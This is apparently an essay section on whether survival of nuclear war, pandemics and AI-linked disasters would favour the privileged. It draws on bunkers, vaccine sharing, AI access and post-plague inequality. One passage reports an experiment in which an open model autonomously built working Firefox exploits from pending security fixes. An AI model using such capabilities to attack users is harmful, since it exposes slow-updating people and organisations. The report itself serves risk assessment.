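Isolation worked well against COVID-19. Islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere, according to the review by Jehn and colleagues. Islands did better even though they generally scored worse on measures of health security. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had about 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 than in normal years, while the rest had 167 more. Many of the successful places were islands, so geography explains some of their success. Longer border closures were associated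 with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. Among non-islands, places with lower income inequality had fewer excess deaths.

In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) proposed ranking islands by how suitable they would be as places for humanity to survive such a pandemic. They also suggested asking the islands' inhabitants how they felt about their country being chosen. In a later article, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, they took the islands' COVID-19 record as support for the idea but found that even the best candidates had lasting weaknesses.

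Small remote communities and subsistence farmers may have a similar advantage, since they have few visitors to bring disease and don't rely on food deliveries. But remote places can rarely afford strong health systems. Even if poor care doubles an infected person's risk of death, roughly as living in a poorer country did for people of the same age during COVID-19, isolation still saves lives if it cuts the chance of infection by more than half.

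Closing borders could plausibly protect islands and villages from a disease that people notice early. In a stealth pandemic, borders would probably close too late, and islands and villages would then lack the hospitals to treat the sick. A long closure would also cause shortages on many islands, because they make neither their own medicines nor their own fuel.

### The Amazon and Manhattan

A reader on Dance of Reason thought that a member of an Amazonian tribe would be likelier to survive a nuclear war than a Wall Street banker, because attackers would target New York and ignore the forest. The reader later added that rural people generally have better chances than city dwellers, that rich countries contain more of the likely targets, and that hunter-gatherers already know how to live off the land.

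Ayala-López replied with a different comparison, between a New Yorker who works on Wall Street and one who lives in a poor part of Queens. Even if the whole city were in danger, Ayala-López argued, the two would be unlikely to have the same chance of surviving. The reader doubted this too, arguing that the rich had no shelters to go to, that news of a war would reach everyone almost at once, and that a missile defence that saved Manhattan would also save Queens.

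The models largely support the reader's comparison between countries. South America and the tropics would cool less than the north in a nuclear winter, and people who use no diesel or fertiliser would lose little if industry failed. In a pandemic, their survival would depend on whether the disease reached the forest. None of the models here covers hunting, fishing or wild food, but Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands are examples of places with little industry that could still feed themselves. In the severe nuclear winter, the comparison between India and the United States matters more because it involves hundreds of millions of people.

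Ayala-López's reply is stronger for famine than for the bombs. A warhead over New York would probably kill both the banker and the resident of Queens. But in the worst war Xia's team modelled, hunger causes more than nine-tenths of the deaths. Famine is more like the slow sinking of the Titanic than the quick loss of the Lusitania, because people have weeks or months to use whatever advantages they have. Someone with a car, a full store of food or a second home on farmland could outlive a neighbour without them.

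Models of national food supply can't show these differences. To map national diets, Xia's team assumed that each country would divide its food evenly, and to estimate deaths, they assumed that it would save as many people as possible. They noted that real distribution would probably be unfair between and within countries. Boyd and Wilson likewise assumed fair distribution when they judged that the islands they studied could feed everyone. If food went to those who could pay, poor people in New Zealand might starve despite the country's surplus. Wilson and colleagues also mention that a collapse of the financial system could leave people unable to buy food at all.

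The objection therefore refutes the claim that most survivors worldwide would be people who were already privileged. Privileged people could still have better chances than their neighbours in many of the places the disaster reached. Survivors of a severe nuclear winter might include prosperous Australians, Indian farmers and Melanesian villagers, along with a small number of unusually well-off people in the north.

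### Location as luck and location for sale

A villager in Vanuatu and a foreign investor with a farm in New Zealand might both survive a nuclear winter because of where they were, but only the investor would have paid to be there. If both had been poor, the villager would still have been somewhere safe but the investor probably wouldn't, so the investor's survival supports Ayala-López's claim.

Some people already think about location in this way. One reader of Boyd and Wilson's summary, who had a job offer and was deciding whether to stay in Britain or move to New Zealand, called the ranking timely. The Dance of Reason reader mentioned American survivalists who move to the countryside, store supplies and learn to hunt, and saw their better chances as the result of choice. But these choices aren't equally open to everyone. Rural land may cost less than a flat in Manhattan, but moving to the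 countryside usually means giving up a city income, and moving abroad also requires a visa.

Safe places differ from one hazard to another, so buying a home in only one place is a gamble. A house beside an intensive farm in New Zealand would be more useful in a nuclear winter than if fuel and fertiliser ran out. Very wealthy people can reduce the risk by owning homes in several places, or by waiting to see what kind of disaster has begun and then leaving. Waiting works only if there is a warning and aircraft are still flying.

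Deontic egalitarians would not object to the villager's good fortune, but they could object to what governments did about it. For example, if Australia could feed 85 million refugees but admitted only those who could pay, it would be selling access to the safety its residents had by luck.

The table compares the main hazards on the assumption that AI causes or worsens the disaster but doesn't hunt for survivors.

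| Hazard | Better places | Worse places | When wealth would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe nuclear winter | Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu, the Solomon Islands | The United States, Russia, China and most of Europe; countries that depend on imported food | If food or entry to a safe country is for sale |
| Loss of electricity and industry | Areas of small-scale farming with few industrial inputs; food exporters with working transport | Large cities; areas of intensive farming without a food surplus | If people can still buy fuel, land or stored food |
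| Pandemic | Islands that close their borders early; remote communities that the disease never reaches | Well-connected places with weak health care | If there is time to isolate, or if hospitals still work |

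## Would shelters, medicines and protective AI reach only a few?

A villager in Vanuatu might survive a nuclear winter without having prepared for one, but somebody has to pay for shelters, vaccines and AI systems that defend hospitals or power grids, and somebody decides who gets them. Ayala-López's claim that survival follows social advantage should therefore apply most strongly to these protections. Whether it holds depends on how well each one works and whether one person's share leaves less for everyone else.

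### Private bunkers

The best-known private shelter belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. His estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai covers more than 2,300 acres and reportedly includes an underground shelter of 5,000 square feet (about 460 square metres) with its own energy source (Fortune, 2026). Workers on the site have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and much of what outsiders know comes from an investigation by Wired. Zuckerberg denies that the shelter is a doomsday bunker and compares it to a basement (Smith, 2024).

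Some of the people building AI have made plans too. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land on the Californian coast that he could fly to. The investor Peter Thiel told Altman that he would escape to New Zealand by private jet in a major disaster or political breakdown. RTÉ reports that New Zealand fast-tracked Thiel's citizenship although he had no immediate plan to live there, and that he applied to build a bunker-like complex of about 18 acres. Local planning commissioners refused permission in 2022.

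Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to a book by the journalist Karen Hao. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* notes that it is unclear who he meant by "we". A remark in a meeting is weak evidence that anyone planned to build one. If a company did shelter its own scientists from a danger it was creating for everyone else, deontic egalitarians would have clear grounds to object, whether or not the shelter worked.

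Nobody knows how common such preparations are. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has guessed that about half of the super-wealthy have some "apocalypse insurance", but the term can mean no more than a house in New Zealand. Quartz lists some cheaper precautions among technology executives, including archery lessons and laser eye surgery (in case glasses become hard to find). *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2022) describes a Texas company whose bunkers range from $40,000 for an emergency hideout of 8 by 12 feet to $8.3 million for a model with a pool and bowling lane. SFist (2017) describes a fifteen-storey block of luxury flats in a former missile silo in Kansas.

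Private bunkers could hardly change the make-up of the surviving population unless almost everyone else died. Suppose that 3,000 billionaires each had a working shelter for 20 people. The shelters would save 60,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of the 80 million who would survive Parfit's hypothetical war that kills 99% of humanity. People in the shelters would make up half of all survivors only if the disaster killed about 99.9985% of humanity. Far more people would survive because they had a well-placed farm, a second home or a passport. The bunker owners might still matter out of proportion to their numbers if they came out with seed, fuel and working machines that other survivors lacked.

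### What a shelter must supply

How long people would need to shelter depends on the hazard. Radiation from fallout drops to about a hundredth of its initial level within two days, so a basement with a few weeks of supplies could save many lives. In a pandemic, people might need to stay apart for a year or more. Harvests would be lowest three to four years after the worst nuclear war that Xia's team modelled, so a one-year supply of food would run out while conditions were still getting worse.

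Twenty people could store enough food and water for two years, but it would take up a lot of space. They would need about 8 tonnes of grain to eat 2,000 calories a day each. Unless they had a safe well, they would have to store about 220 cubic metres of water to have 15 litres a day each for drinking, cooking and washing. They would also need clean air, power, medicines, sewage disposal, and spare parts for their equipment.

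Growing food in a sealed bunker is harder than storing it. Rushkoff points out that a commercial indoor farm can throw out a contaminated crop and bring in new soil, but a sealed bunker can't. Private islands have a similar weakness because they need deliveries of staples and regular servicing of solar panels and water filters. In Rushkoff's view, their wealthy residents depend on supply chains more than other people do.

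Bunker owners also depend on their staff. Rushkoff describes meeting five very wealthy investors, one of whom had nearly finished an underground bunker and asked how to keep authority over his guards once society had collapsed and money was worthless. The investors considered secret combination locks on the food, disciplinary collars, and robots in place of guards. A billionaire's former bodyguard told the BBC that the security team's first priority would be to get rid of the boss and take the bunker.

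These are two journalists' anecdotes, but the difficulty they describe is real. Ownership protects people only while courts and police enforce it. After a collapse, control of a billionaire's bunker would probably pass to whoever had the weapons or could keep the generator running, so the survivors might be guards and mechanics of modest means. Survival would still be unequal, since it would depend on access to the bunker, but it would not preserve the old ranking by wealth. Reliable robots could preserve that ranking, because the owner would not need anyone's loyalty.

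Stocking a shelter with food in ordinary times takes little from anyone, because farmers can grow more to replace it. Buying the same food during a famine leaves less for other people. A household that isolates early in a pandemic even protects its neighbours, because it doesn't pass on the disease.

Guarded shelters face a conflict when hungry people arrive at the gate. JC Cole, a security-minded developer whom Rushkoff visited, wants to sell places on guarded farms near New York for $3 million. He worries less about armed gangs than about a woman with a baby asking for food. He therefore proposes funding a network of local farms that would leave fewer people hungry. Nobody had invested when Rushkoff wrote.

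### Official bunkers and public refuges

Governments have long planned to protect their leaders. During the Cold War, the United States kept a secret bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia, which the Washington Post revealed in 1992. Unlike Zuckerberg's shelter, such plans have a public justification, because a working government can ration food and stop wars from spreading. That justifies protecting the people who do these jobs, but not their wealthy friends, or officials who expect to survive a risk they chose to impose on everyone else.

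Ordinary citizens' access to shelters has varied by country. President Kennedy encouraged Americans to build their own, which was of little use to people in rented flats. Since the 1960s, Switzerland has required new buildings to include shelters or contribute payments towards public ones. It now has about 9 million places, roughly one for every resident. A country can therefore provide shelter for more than a privileged few, although few poor countries could afford the Swiss system. The Swiss shelters would be far more useful against bombs and fallout than in a famine lasting years.

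Proposals for refuges aim instead to keep a small group alive so that humanity can recover. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson suggests filling one with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since they would know how to live without industry. They could rotate in and out to keep their skills fresh. Unlike in the usual picture of a refuge, the places would go to some of the world's poorest people. The plan would also use them as a means to the survival of the species, so their consent would matter a great deal.

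In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Nick Beckstead (2015) doubts that purpose-built refuges would add much. Many people already live in remote places, serve on submarines or have access to bunkers. A refuge makes a difference only if a disaster kills all of them but spares the people inside, and few disasters would do that. Boyd and Wilson's plan to use whole islands is less open to this objection because the islands already have large populations and nobody has to select the residents.

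When someone has to choose who gets a place, a lottery gives everyone an equal chance but may leave out people with vital skills. Reserving some places for those people would lower everyone else's chances only slightly. Suppose a city of a million people has a refuge with 1,000 places. A pure lottery gives everyone a 0.1% chance. If the organisers reserve 100 places for doctors, farmers and engineers, everyone else still has a chance of about 0.09%. Selling the places would be much harder to defend, because buyers would get in for their money rather than for what they could do for the other survivors.

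### Vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccine rollout gives the best evidence of how a scarce medicine reaches people in a global emergency. By the end of 2021, about half of the world's people had received two doses, but the share was around 75% in high-income countries and less than 2% in some low-income ones.

In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of transmission to death records from 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. Using excess deaths, they estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year, or 63% of those that would otherwise have occurred. In the poorer countries eligible for subsidised doses through COVAX, the international sharing scheme, it prevented an estimated 41%.

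The team also estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 600,000 more deaths if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021. In low-income countries, vaccines would have saved more than twice as many lives as they did.

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), by Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick, models a bigger change, in which governments shared doses according to need instead of wealth. Using data from 152 countries, the team estimated that about 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021, or about 3.8 million fewer if rich countries had also kept their restrictions for longer to make up for having fewer doses. The smaller figure equals about 9% of the excess deaths in the pandemic's first two years.

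Both estimates depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved and whether poorer countries could have delivered the extra doses. The reason sharing saves lives is more certain. COVID-19 was much deadlier for old people, so a dose given to a young adult in a rich country was likely to save far fewer lives than one given to an old person still waiting elsewhere. Vaccinating one person gives others some protection by slowing the disease, but while supplies are short it also leaves somebody else without a dose.

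An engineered pathogen could make the shortage worse. The first COVID-19 vaccine to pass full trials won approval almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In 2021 the G7 governments adopted a goal of 100 days for future vaccines. But if 1,000 people were infected with a new disease and cases doubled every three days, the total would pass 8 billion after about 69 days. Growth would slow before then, as fewer people were left to infect, but most infections would still come before day 100. Poor countries got their COVID-19 vaccines months late, and with a similar delay they would get none in time.

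A deadlier virus would also make governments less willing to share vaccines. India, a major supplier to COVAX, held back most vaccine exports from spring to late autumn 2021, although the virus killed only about 1% of infected people or fewer. Few governments would export doses against a virus that killed a third of them. Production might stop if factory workers fell ill or stayed at home. The earliest doses would probably go to the few countries with vaccine factories, and within them to officials, soldiers and factory staff. In the worst case, the attackers would have prepared their own protection before the attack.

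Reusable respirators work against many airborne diseases, so governments can stockpile them before anyone knows what the pathogen will be. They are cheap enough for most countries to supply to essential workers, and each wearer is also less likely to infect other people. These stockpiles would equalize risk more than a promise to share vaccines once they are developed.

### Who has strong AI in late 2026?

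AI could help people prepare for a disaster or respond to one. A model that finds flaws in software lets a hospital or power company fix them before attackers strike. Early access could matter a great deal, because an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Other systems could suggest drugs to test, or find new routes for food when ports close.

The strongest models are closed, so people can use them only through the companies that own them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score on an index of general ability and finding the first day a public closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Earlier in the year, the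 research group Epoch AI put the average gap at four months.

The gap seems wider in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model's scores matched those of the best closed models from 6–7 months earlier. The two studies used different tests, so Barry's slightly larger figure doesn't show that the gap has started to widen again.

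A lag of a few months is short compared with the wait for vaccines in poor countries. But these figures cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their staff could be further ahead than the lag in public models.

### When one user's defence exposes another

Unlike a dose of vaccine, a copy of a model isn't used up when someone uses it, and fixing a flaw in a shared program protects everyone who installs the update. But attackers can also use the fix to find the flaw. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart describe an offline experiment in which an open model, GLM 5.3, studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from Firefox users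 who visited a web page the model had made. The researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better prompting might work.

A published fix helps people who update quickly but may leave those who update slowly in more danger than before. A bank with a security team is likely to update quickly, and a rural clinic with old computers slowly. Skilled people are also in limited supply. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush to repair critical flaws in October 2026 that strained emergency cybersecurity teams, though Lambert took it as a sign that the system was working. In a larger emergency, the teams would have to choose whom to help first, and poorer organisations might wait longest.

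The egalitarian case for releasing strong models to everyone at once is that poorer users would get better tools, but attackers would get them too. If the companies that have the models first use their head start to repair widely used software, poorer users benefit as long as the updates reach them. The head start won't help them if the companies use it to protect only themselves and their paying customers.

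### Computing power and location

Using a model also takes computing power. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill about 550 gigabytes of memory, some 34 times what an ordinary laptop has, so few clinics or village councils could run it themselves.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. The remaining 18% or so went to countries with nearly four-fifths of the world's people, so the United States has received roughly 75 times as much per person as those countries. The American share is growing, and was 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips but gets less computing power from them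 because it relies more on weaker ones.

People in countries without their own AI can rent it from abroad. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) counts users in nearly 150 countries. But renting AI requires working networks and a provider that is willing and legally able to serve foreigners, and both could fail in a disaster. The United States and China would also be among the countries worst hit by a severe nuclear winter, while Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands could feed themselves but have hardly any computing power. AI would probably help most before a nuclear war, by improving warnings, stockpiles and plans.

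### Expertise for the poor, or exclusion

Cheap AI could still narrow the gap in protection, because expert advice is one of the things poor regions lack. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. Tools like this would keep working after data centres had failed, provided that people could charge their phones. A similar model might help a nurse treat an unfamiliar disease or a farmer manage without fertiliser, and rich people's use of their own copies would not leave less for anyone else.

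*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a hopeful future in which anyone can get expert help and location stops mattering, and a darker one in which rich regions no longer need the labour or markets of poor ones and bypass them. Lechuga López and Lara think a middle path is the most plausible, in which people who are already well off gain most and everyone else slowly loses access and influence.

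The mechanism it proposes could matter in a disaster. AI systems that allocate credit, insurance or public support tend to favour people whose identity and transactions they can check. People without records are refused, so they build up no records and are more likely to be refused again. If a government used such a system to ration food, the system might serve a salaried worker with a registered address and miss a street trader who had always dealt in cash, even if nobody intended that.

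The evidence on either side is thin. The cassava tool solves one well-defined problem, and *The Invisibility Hypothesis* makes an argument about the future without measuring exclusion. The paper is more convincing on the limits of advice. A model that recommends a drug can't supply it, the fuel to deliver it or an official who will release it. Open-weight models would probably spread knowledge faster than COVID-19 vaccines spread, but do much less to spread the goods people need to act on it.

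Access to protection may also be unequal within countries. Lechuga López and Lara expect elites in poor regions, who have capital and foreign connections, to stay linked to the AI economy while their poorer neighbours drop out of it. A doctor in Lagos with a generator and a satellite link might then be better protected than a poor patient in Chicago.

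## Have great disasters left survivors more equal or less?

Wealth can help someone survive a disaster and still be worth much less afterwards. The egalitarian argument is strongest if the hierarchy among survivors lasts, but some of the worst disasters in history left survivors more equal than before. In *The Great Leveler*, the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel draws on such cases to argue that only violent shocks have significantly reduced economic inequality since farming began. He names four kinds: mass-mobilisation war, transformative revolution, state collapse and catastrophic plague.

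His explanation starts from power. For most of recorded history, people close to the state grew rich from pay, favours, corruption and extortion, so economic inequality lasted as long as the political order that enforced it. A shock reduces inequality if it breaks that order or destroys the fortunes that people made under it. Once peace returns, inequality grows again. Near the end of the book, Scheidel warns that equality was almost always "brought forth in sorrow", a line that Eaton (2017) quotes in *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?*

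If Scheidel is right, a disaster that leaves survivors might be one of the few events that could bring down an entrenched elite. Egalitarians would then have less reason to expect the society that follows to be hierarchical.

### How the Black Death reduced inequality

The Black Death reached Europe in late 1347. By 1352 it had killed about half the people of Europe and the Mediterranean, according to Guido Alfani's *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*. The plague left land and buildings intact, so landowners had the same fields but far fewer people to work them, and they had to compete for labour.

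Alfani, an economic historian at Bocconi University in Milan, uses a simple model to show the effect. Output Y depends on land R, labour L and technology A, which stays the same:

Y = A·R^α·L^β, with α + β = 1

If landowners and workers each earn what the last unit of land or labour adds to output, the rent on a unit of land is r = αY/R and the wage is w = βY/L. Dividing one by the other gives:

r/w = (α/β)·(L/R)

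Halving the number of workers therefore halves rent relative to wages. If α and β are both 0.5, wages rise by about 41% and rent per hectare falls by about 29%.

When rent per hectare falls, landlords' incomes don't necessarily fall relative to workers', because landlords die too. If half of each group dies, each surviving landlord owns twice as much land on average, and the ratio of a landlord's income to a worker's stays the same. In this model, incomes become more equal only if a larger share of landlords than of workers survives, or if land passes to more people. By the rough English figures given earlier, about 27% of great landholders and 40% of villagers died. With those death rates, a landlord's income would fall by about 18% relative to a worker's. Unequal survival would have made the living slightly more equal, because more landlords shared the income from the same land than if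 both groups had died at the same rate.

Land passed to more people after the plague. Inheritance rules in much of Europe divided property among heirs, so the deaths broke up many large estates within a few years. Some heirs sold land they couldn't or didn't want to work, just as higher wages were allowing labourers to buy, some for the first time.

The change affected status as well as income. According to Scheidel, an English law of 1363 allowed everyone except the lowliest manual labourers to wear fur from the animals assigned to their rank, and people soon ignored even that restriction. English landlords' income from land fell by 20–30% in the first half of the fifteenth century.

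The best measurements come from Italy. A World Economic Forum article (2017) compares the share of wealth that the richest 10% of Italians held just before the plague with the European share in 2010, which was 64%. In *Pandemics and inequality*, Alfani (2020) estimates that the richest 10% then lost 15–20% of all wealth. If they had held about 64% before the plague, this would have left them with roughly 44–49%. They did not regain their old share until the later seventeenth century.

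Tax records from individual towns and villages show how much the effect varied. The figures are Gini coefficients of household wealth, so lower numbers mean more equality.

| Place | Before the plague | After the plague |
|---|---|---|
| Prato, Tuscany | 0.703 (1325) | 0.487 (1356) |
| Santa Maria Impruneta, Tuscany | 0.556 (1330) | 0.357 (1350) |
| Toulouse, France | 0.752 (1335) | 0.606 (1398) |
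| Albi, France | 0.637 (1343) | 0.628 (1357) |
| Munich, Germany | 0.747 (about 1350) | 0.659 (1400) |

In Prato the coefficient had risen back to 0.743 by 1402 but later settled below its old level. In Santa Maria Impruneta, a village of about 120 households, inequality did not return to its earlier peak until the eighteenth century.

These records cover only taxable property, mainly land and buildings, and usually leave out households that owned nothing. In *Economic inequality in preindustrial Europe, 1300-1800*, Alfani puts such households at 3–7% of the Italian total and finds that including them doesn't change the direction of the trend. The fall in inequality also appears in too many places to be an accident of record-keeping.

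Spain was an exception. Income inequality there seems to have grown for about four decades after the plague, though the evidence is indirect. Much of Spain had few people and plenty of land before 1348, so losing workers disrupted towns and trade without easing any shortage of land. Income per person did not rise above its pre-plague level for good until after 1820.

### Later plagues that changed little

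Mass death alone is not enough to reduce inequality, as the plagues of the seventeenth century show. The plague of 1629–30 killed about a third of the people of northern Italy. It killed about 59% in Padua and 62% in Verona, more than the average for the Black Death. Yet wealth inequality rose in both cities between about 1600 and 1650, much as it did in Cherasco, a town the plague missed. Bergamo lost 38% of its people, but its Gini coefficient fell only from 0.723 to 0.715 before rising to 0.764 by 1700.

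Most towns have records only every few decades, which could hide a short-lived change, but the city of Ivrea's are unusually complete. Inequality there fell during the plague, but by 1632 it was already above its pre-plague level. Alfani, Di Tullio and Fochesato (2025), in *Wealth inequality and epidemics in the Republic of Venice (1400–1800)*, confirm the pattern with more data. The plague killed 40% of the population they studied without causing any large or lasting reduction in inequality.

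Alfani's main explanation is that rich families had prepared. As plague kept coming back after the Black Death, they began to use entails, legal arrangements that pass most of a family's property undivided from one generation to the next. Tuscans rarely used entails before 1348, but they were common by the second half of the fifteenth century. When plague killed the head of a rich family, the estate stayed whole and little land came up for sale.

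Wages did not rise either. In Milan they stayed flat after the plague killed an estimated 46% of the population. Alfani suggests that demand for labour fell along with supply, because the plague killed skilled workers and the merchants who organised production, while competitors in northern Europe, where fewer people had died, took over Italian markets. Many surviving merchants also moved their money from manufacturing into land. He admits that much of this explanation is hypothetical, but the flat wages are well documented.

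Like today's owners of private bunkers, the Italian families prepared for a known danger, but they did so with a legal document. This worked because courts still enforced property rights after a third of the population had died.

### Scarce workers and tighter serfdom

Surviving labourers gained from the Black Death only where they could refuse bad terms. Several governments tried to hold down pay by decree, but in western Europe the decrees soon proved unworkable and serfdom declined. In eastern Europe, lords short of workers tied peasants more tightly to their estates, in what historians call the second serfdom.

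Economists have long disagreed about which result to expect. Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that landowners have most reason to use slaves or serfs when labour is scarce, because free workers are then expensive. The Caribbean fits his account, since Europeans brought slaves to islands whose populations had collapsed. Other scholars argue that the same scarcity ended serfdom in western Europe, because serfs could leave for better terms elsewhere.

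*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) combines the two effects in one model. An employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", meaning guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and other means of coercion. At the same time, he offers a worker a contract that sets a wage if her work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If she refuses, she gets ū − g, where ū is the value of her best alternative and g is the harm he can do her before she escapes. She accepts any offer worth at least that much. If her alternative is worth 10 and the harm is 4, he needs to offer only 6.

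A worker who accepts the offer then chooses her effort, a, which is the probability that the work succeeds. Success yields x units of output, which the employer sells at price P. Each extra unit of coercion, g, lets him cut the wage for success by one unit, which saves him a on average because he pays that wage with probability a. Coercion is therefore worth more to him when his workers work harder. The effort he wants depends on the gap between Px, the value of a success, and ū, the value of the worker's alternative, because a better alternative raises the wage he has to offer. When the gap widens, he demands more effort and uses more coercion.

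A plague raises both the value of a successful harvest (Px) and the value of a peasant's alternative (ū). Each harvest sells for more because fewer people are growing food, and workers become more valuable in towns and other trades. Suppose that before the plague a successful harvest was worth 20 and a peasant's alternative was worth 8, a gap of 12.

- If the harvest rises to 22 and the alternative to 14, the gap shrinks to 8 and lords use less coercion.
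- If the harvest rises to 26 and the alternative only to 9, the gap grows to 17 and lords use more.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky think depopulation in eastern Europe probably raised food prices by more than it improved workers' alternatives, whereas western serfs could find work in the towns. In their model, coercion always lowers total welfare, because the employer spends resources on guns only to take something from the worker.

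The model explains why the same labour shortage can free workers in one place and bind them in another, but predicting the result requires information about prices and workers' alternatives. The model also takes the cost of coercion as given, although a disaster could change that cost by changing the law, technology or whether employers control the state.

Sixteenth-century Mexico shows how long coercion can hold wages down. Epidemics and conquest may have reduced the population of its most crowded areas by more than 80%, yet real wages did not begin to rise until the early seventeenth century, when workers gained some freedom to choose their employers. Scheidel attributes the delay to forced labour, which the Spanish took over from earlier rulers and relied on heavily.

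### Did ordinary people gain when states collapsed?

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that the end of an empire could bring slaves and heavily taxed farmers freedom, lower taxes and the cancellation of debts. Most surviving accounts of collapse, he notes, come from officials, priests and landowners, who had the most to lose. Kemp calls a society a "Goliath" when a few people dominate the rest by controlling food, weapons and information. He argues that the rise of such societies usually brought more killing than their fall.

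Early farmers could often escape domination by moving away. Settlements in many parts of the world went through a similar cycle. Large houses and temples appeared as inequality grew, and then people rebelled or left, often after a shock such as a drought. Larger states made it harder to rebel or leave, and outside pressure became the more common cause of collapse.

Kemp's evidence that people benefited from collapse includes skeletons. People seem to have grown taller and healthier after the collapses of the early and late Bronze Age, which suggests that they ate better once rulers stopped taking some of their harvest.

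Height is an ambiguous guide, however. Willem Jongman and colleagues (2019) found that as the Roman Empire's population grew, people became shorter and less healthy even though their diets improved, and that their health recovered as the population shrank. They blame diseases that spread through crowded towns and long-distance trade. If they are right, people could have grown taller after the empire fell because they caught fewer infections, even if their rulers took as much as before. The historian Bret Devereaux adds that wealthy Romans usually cremated their dead, so the skeletons may under-represent the tallest and best-fed people.

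A fall in population could also explain some of the gains. If each survivor has more land, people can eat better without any change in who rules them, as many did after the Black Death. So taller skeletons alone don't show that collapse made a society less hierarchical.

Kemp accepts that some collapses were terrible for ordinary people. Regions that had specialised in one product for the Roman market suffered badly when trade broke down. In the Americas, Australia and Hawaii, colonisation killed up to 90% of the population, and the survivors lived under brutal foreign rule. Kemp classes this as the rise of a new Goliath, although it was also a collapse for the colonised peoples. His generalisation therefore fits cases where the rulers fell much better than cases where stronger rulers replaced them.

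Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse than most earlier ones. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI would make the fighting deadlier. Few people today could leave the city and feed themselves, and factories often hold less than a month's supply of critical parts. A failure in one network could bring down others, because countries depend on each other for so much. Even if collapse destroyed today's hierarchies, he fears that a new global Goliath would eventually rise, probably through extreme violence.

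### Disasters under governments that survive

Recent disasters, which have mostly left governments, courts and property registers in place, offer little evidence that disasters make survivors more equal. In *Damages Done*, Howell and Elliott (2021) followed a nationally representative sample of American families from 1999 to 2013 and compared changes in their wealth with natural hazard damage in their counties. The sample had nearly 3,500 families, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Natural Disasters, FEMA Aid Widen Racial Wealth Gap* (2018).

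As damage in a county increased, white residents tended to gain wealth and Black residents tended to lose it. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study finds white wealth rises after disasters* reports that renters in the hardest-hit counties ended up with $61,000 less on average than renters in counties with few disasters, and that the gap between homeowners and renters widened by $133,000. These figures imply that homeowners gained about $72,000.

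Disaster aid seems to have added to inequality. The Black Wealth Data Center's *As Disaster Costs Rise, So Does Inequality* summarises an analysis by Howell and Elliott in which the racial wealth gap grew more in counties that received more money from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, even when the damage was the same. One reason may be that federal money attracts private investment, which benefits people who already own property in the area.

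The study doesn't rule out other explanations, since counties that receive more aid may differ in ways that also affect the wealth gap. It is also a poor test of what happened after the Black Death, because these hazards killed too few people to make labour scarce. It is more relevant to recovery, since the people who had the most may recover best when officials try to restore what people had before.

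Pandemics that kill a small share of the population have not levelled incomes. Alfani cites a study by Galletta and Giommoni (2020) that found the 1918 influenza increased income inequality. That pandemic killed too few people to change the balance between land and labour as the Black Death had. For COVID-19, Alfani (2024), in *Inequality in history*, compares the richest 10% of Americans in 2010 and 2021, after the worst of the pandemic. Their share of income rose from 43.9% to 45.6%, while their share of wealth hardly moved, from 70.9% to 70.7%. These figures can't isolate the effect of COVID-19, because so much else happened in those eleven years, but they show no great levelling.

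### Equal survivors and unequal victims

All these figures cover only the living, so they can make a disaster look less harmful than it was. Poverty rates have the same problem. Alfani notes that an epidemic can reduce poverty either by redistributing wealth to the poor or by killing them.

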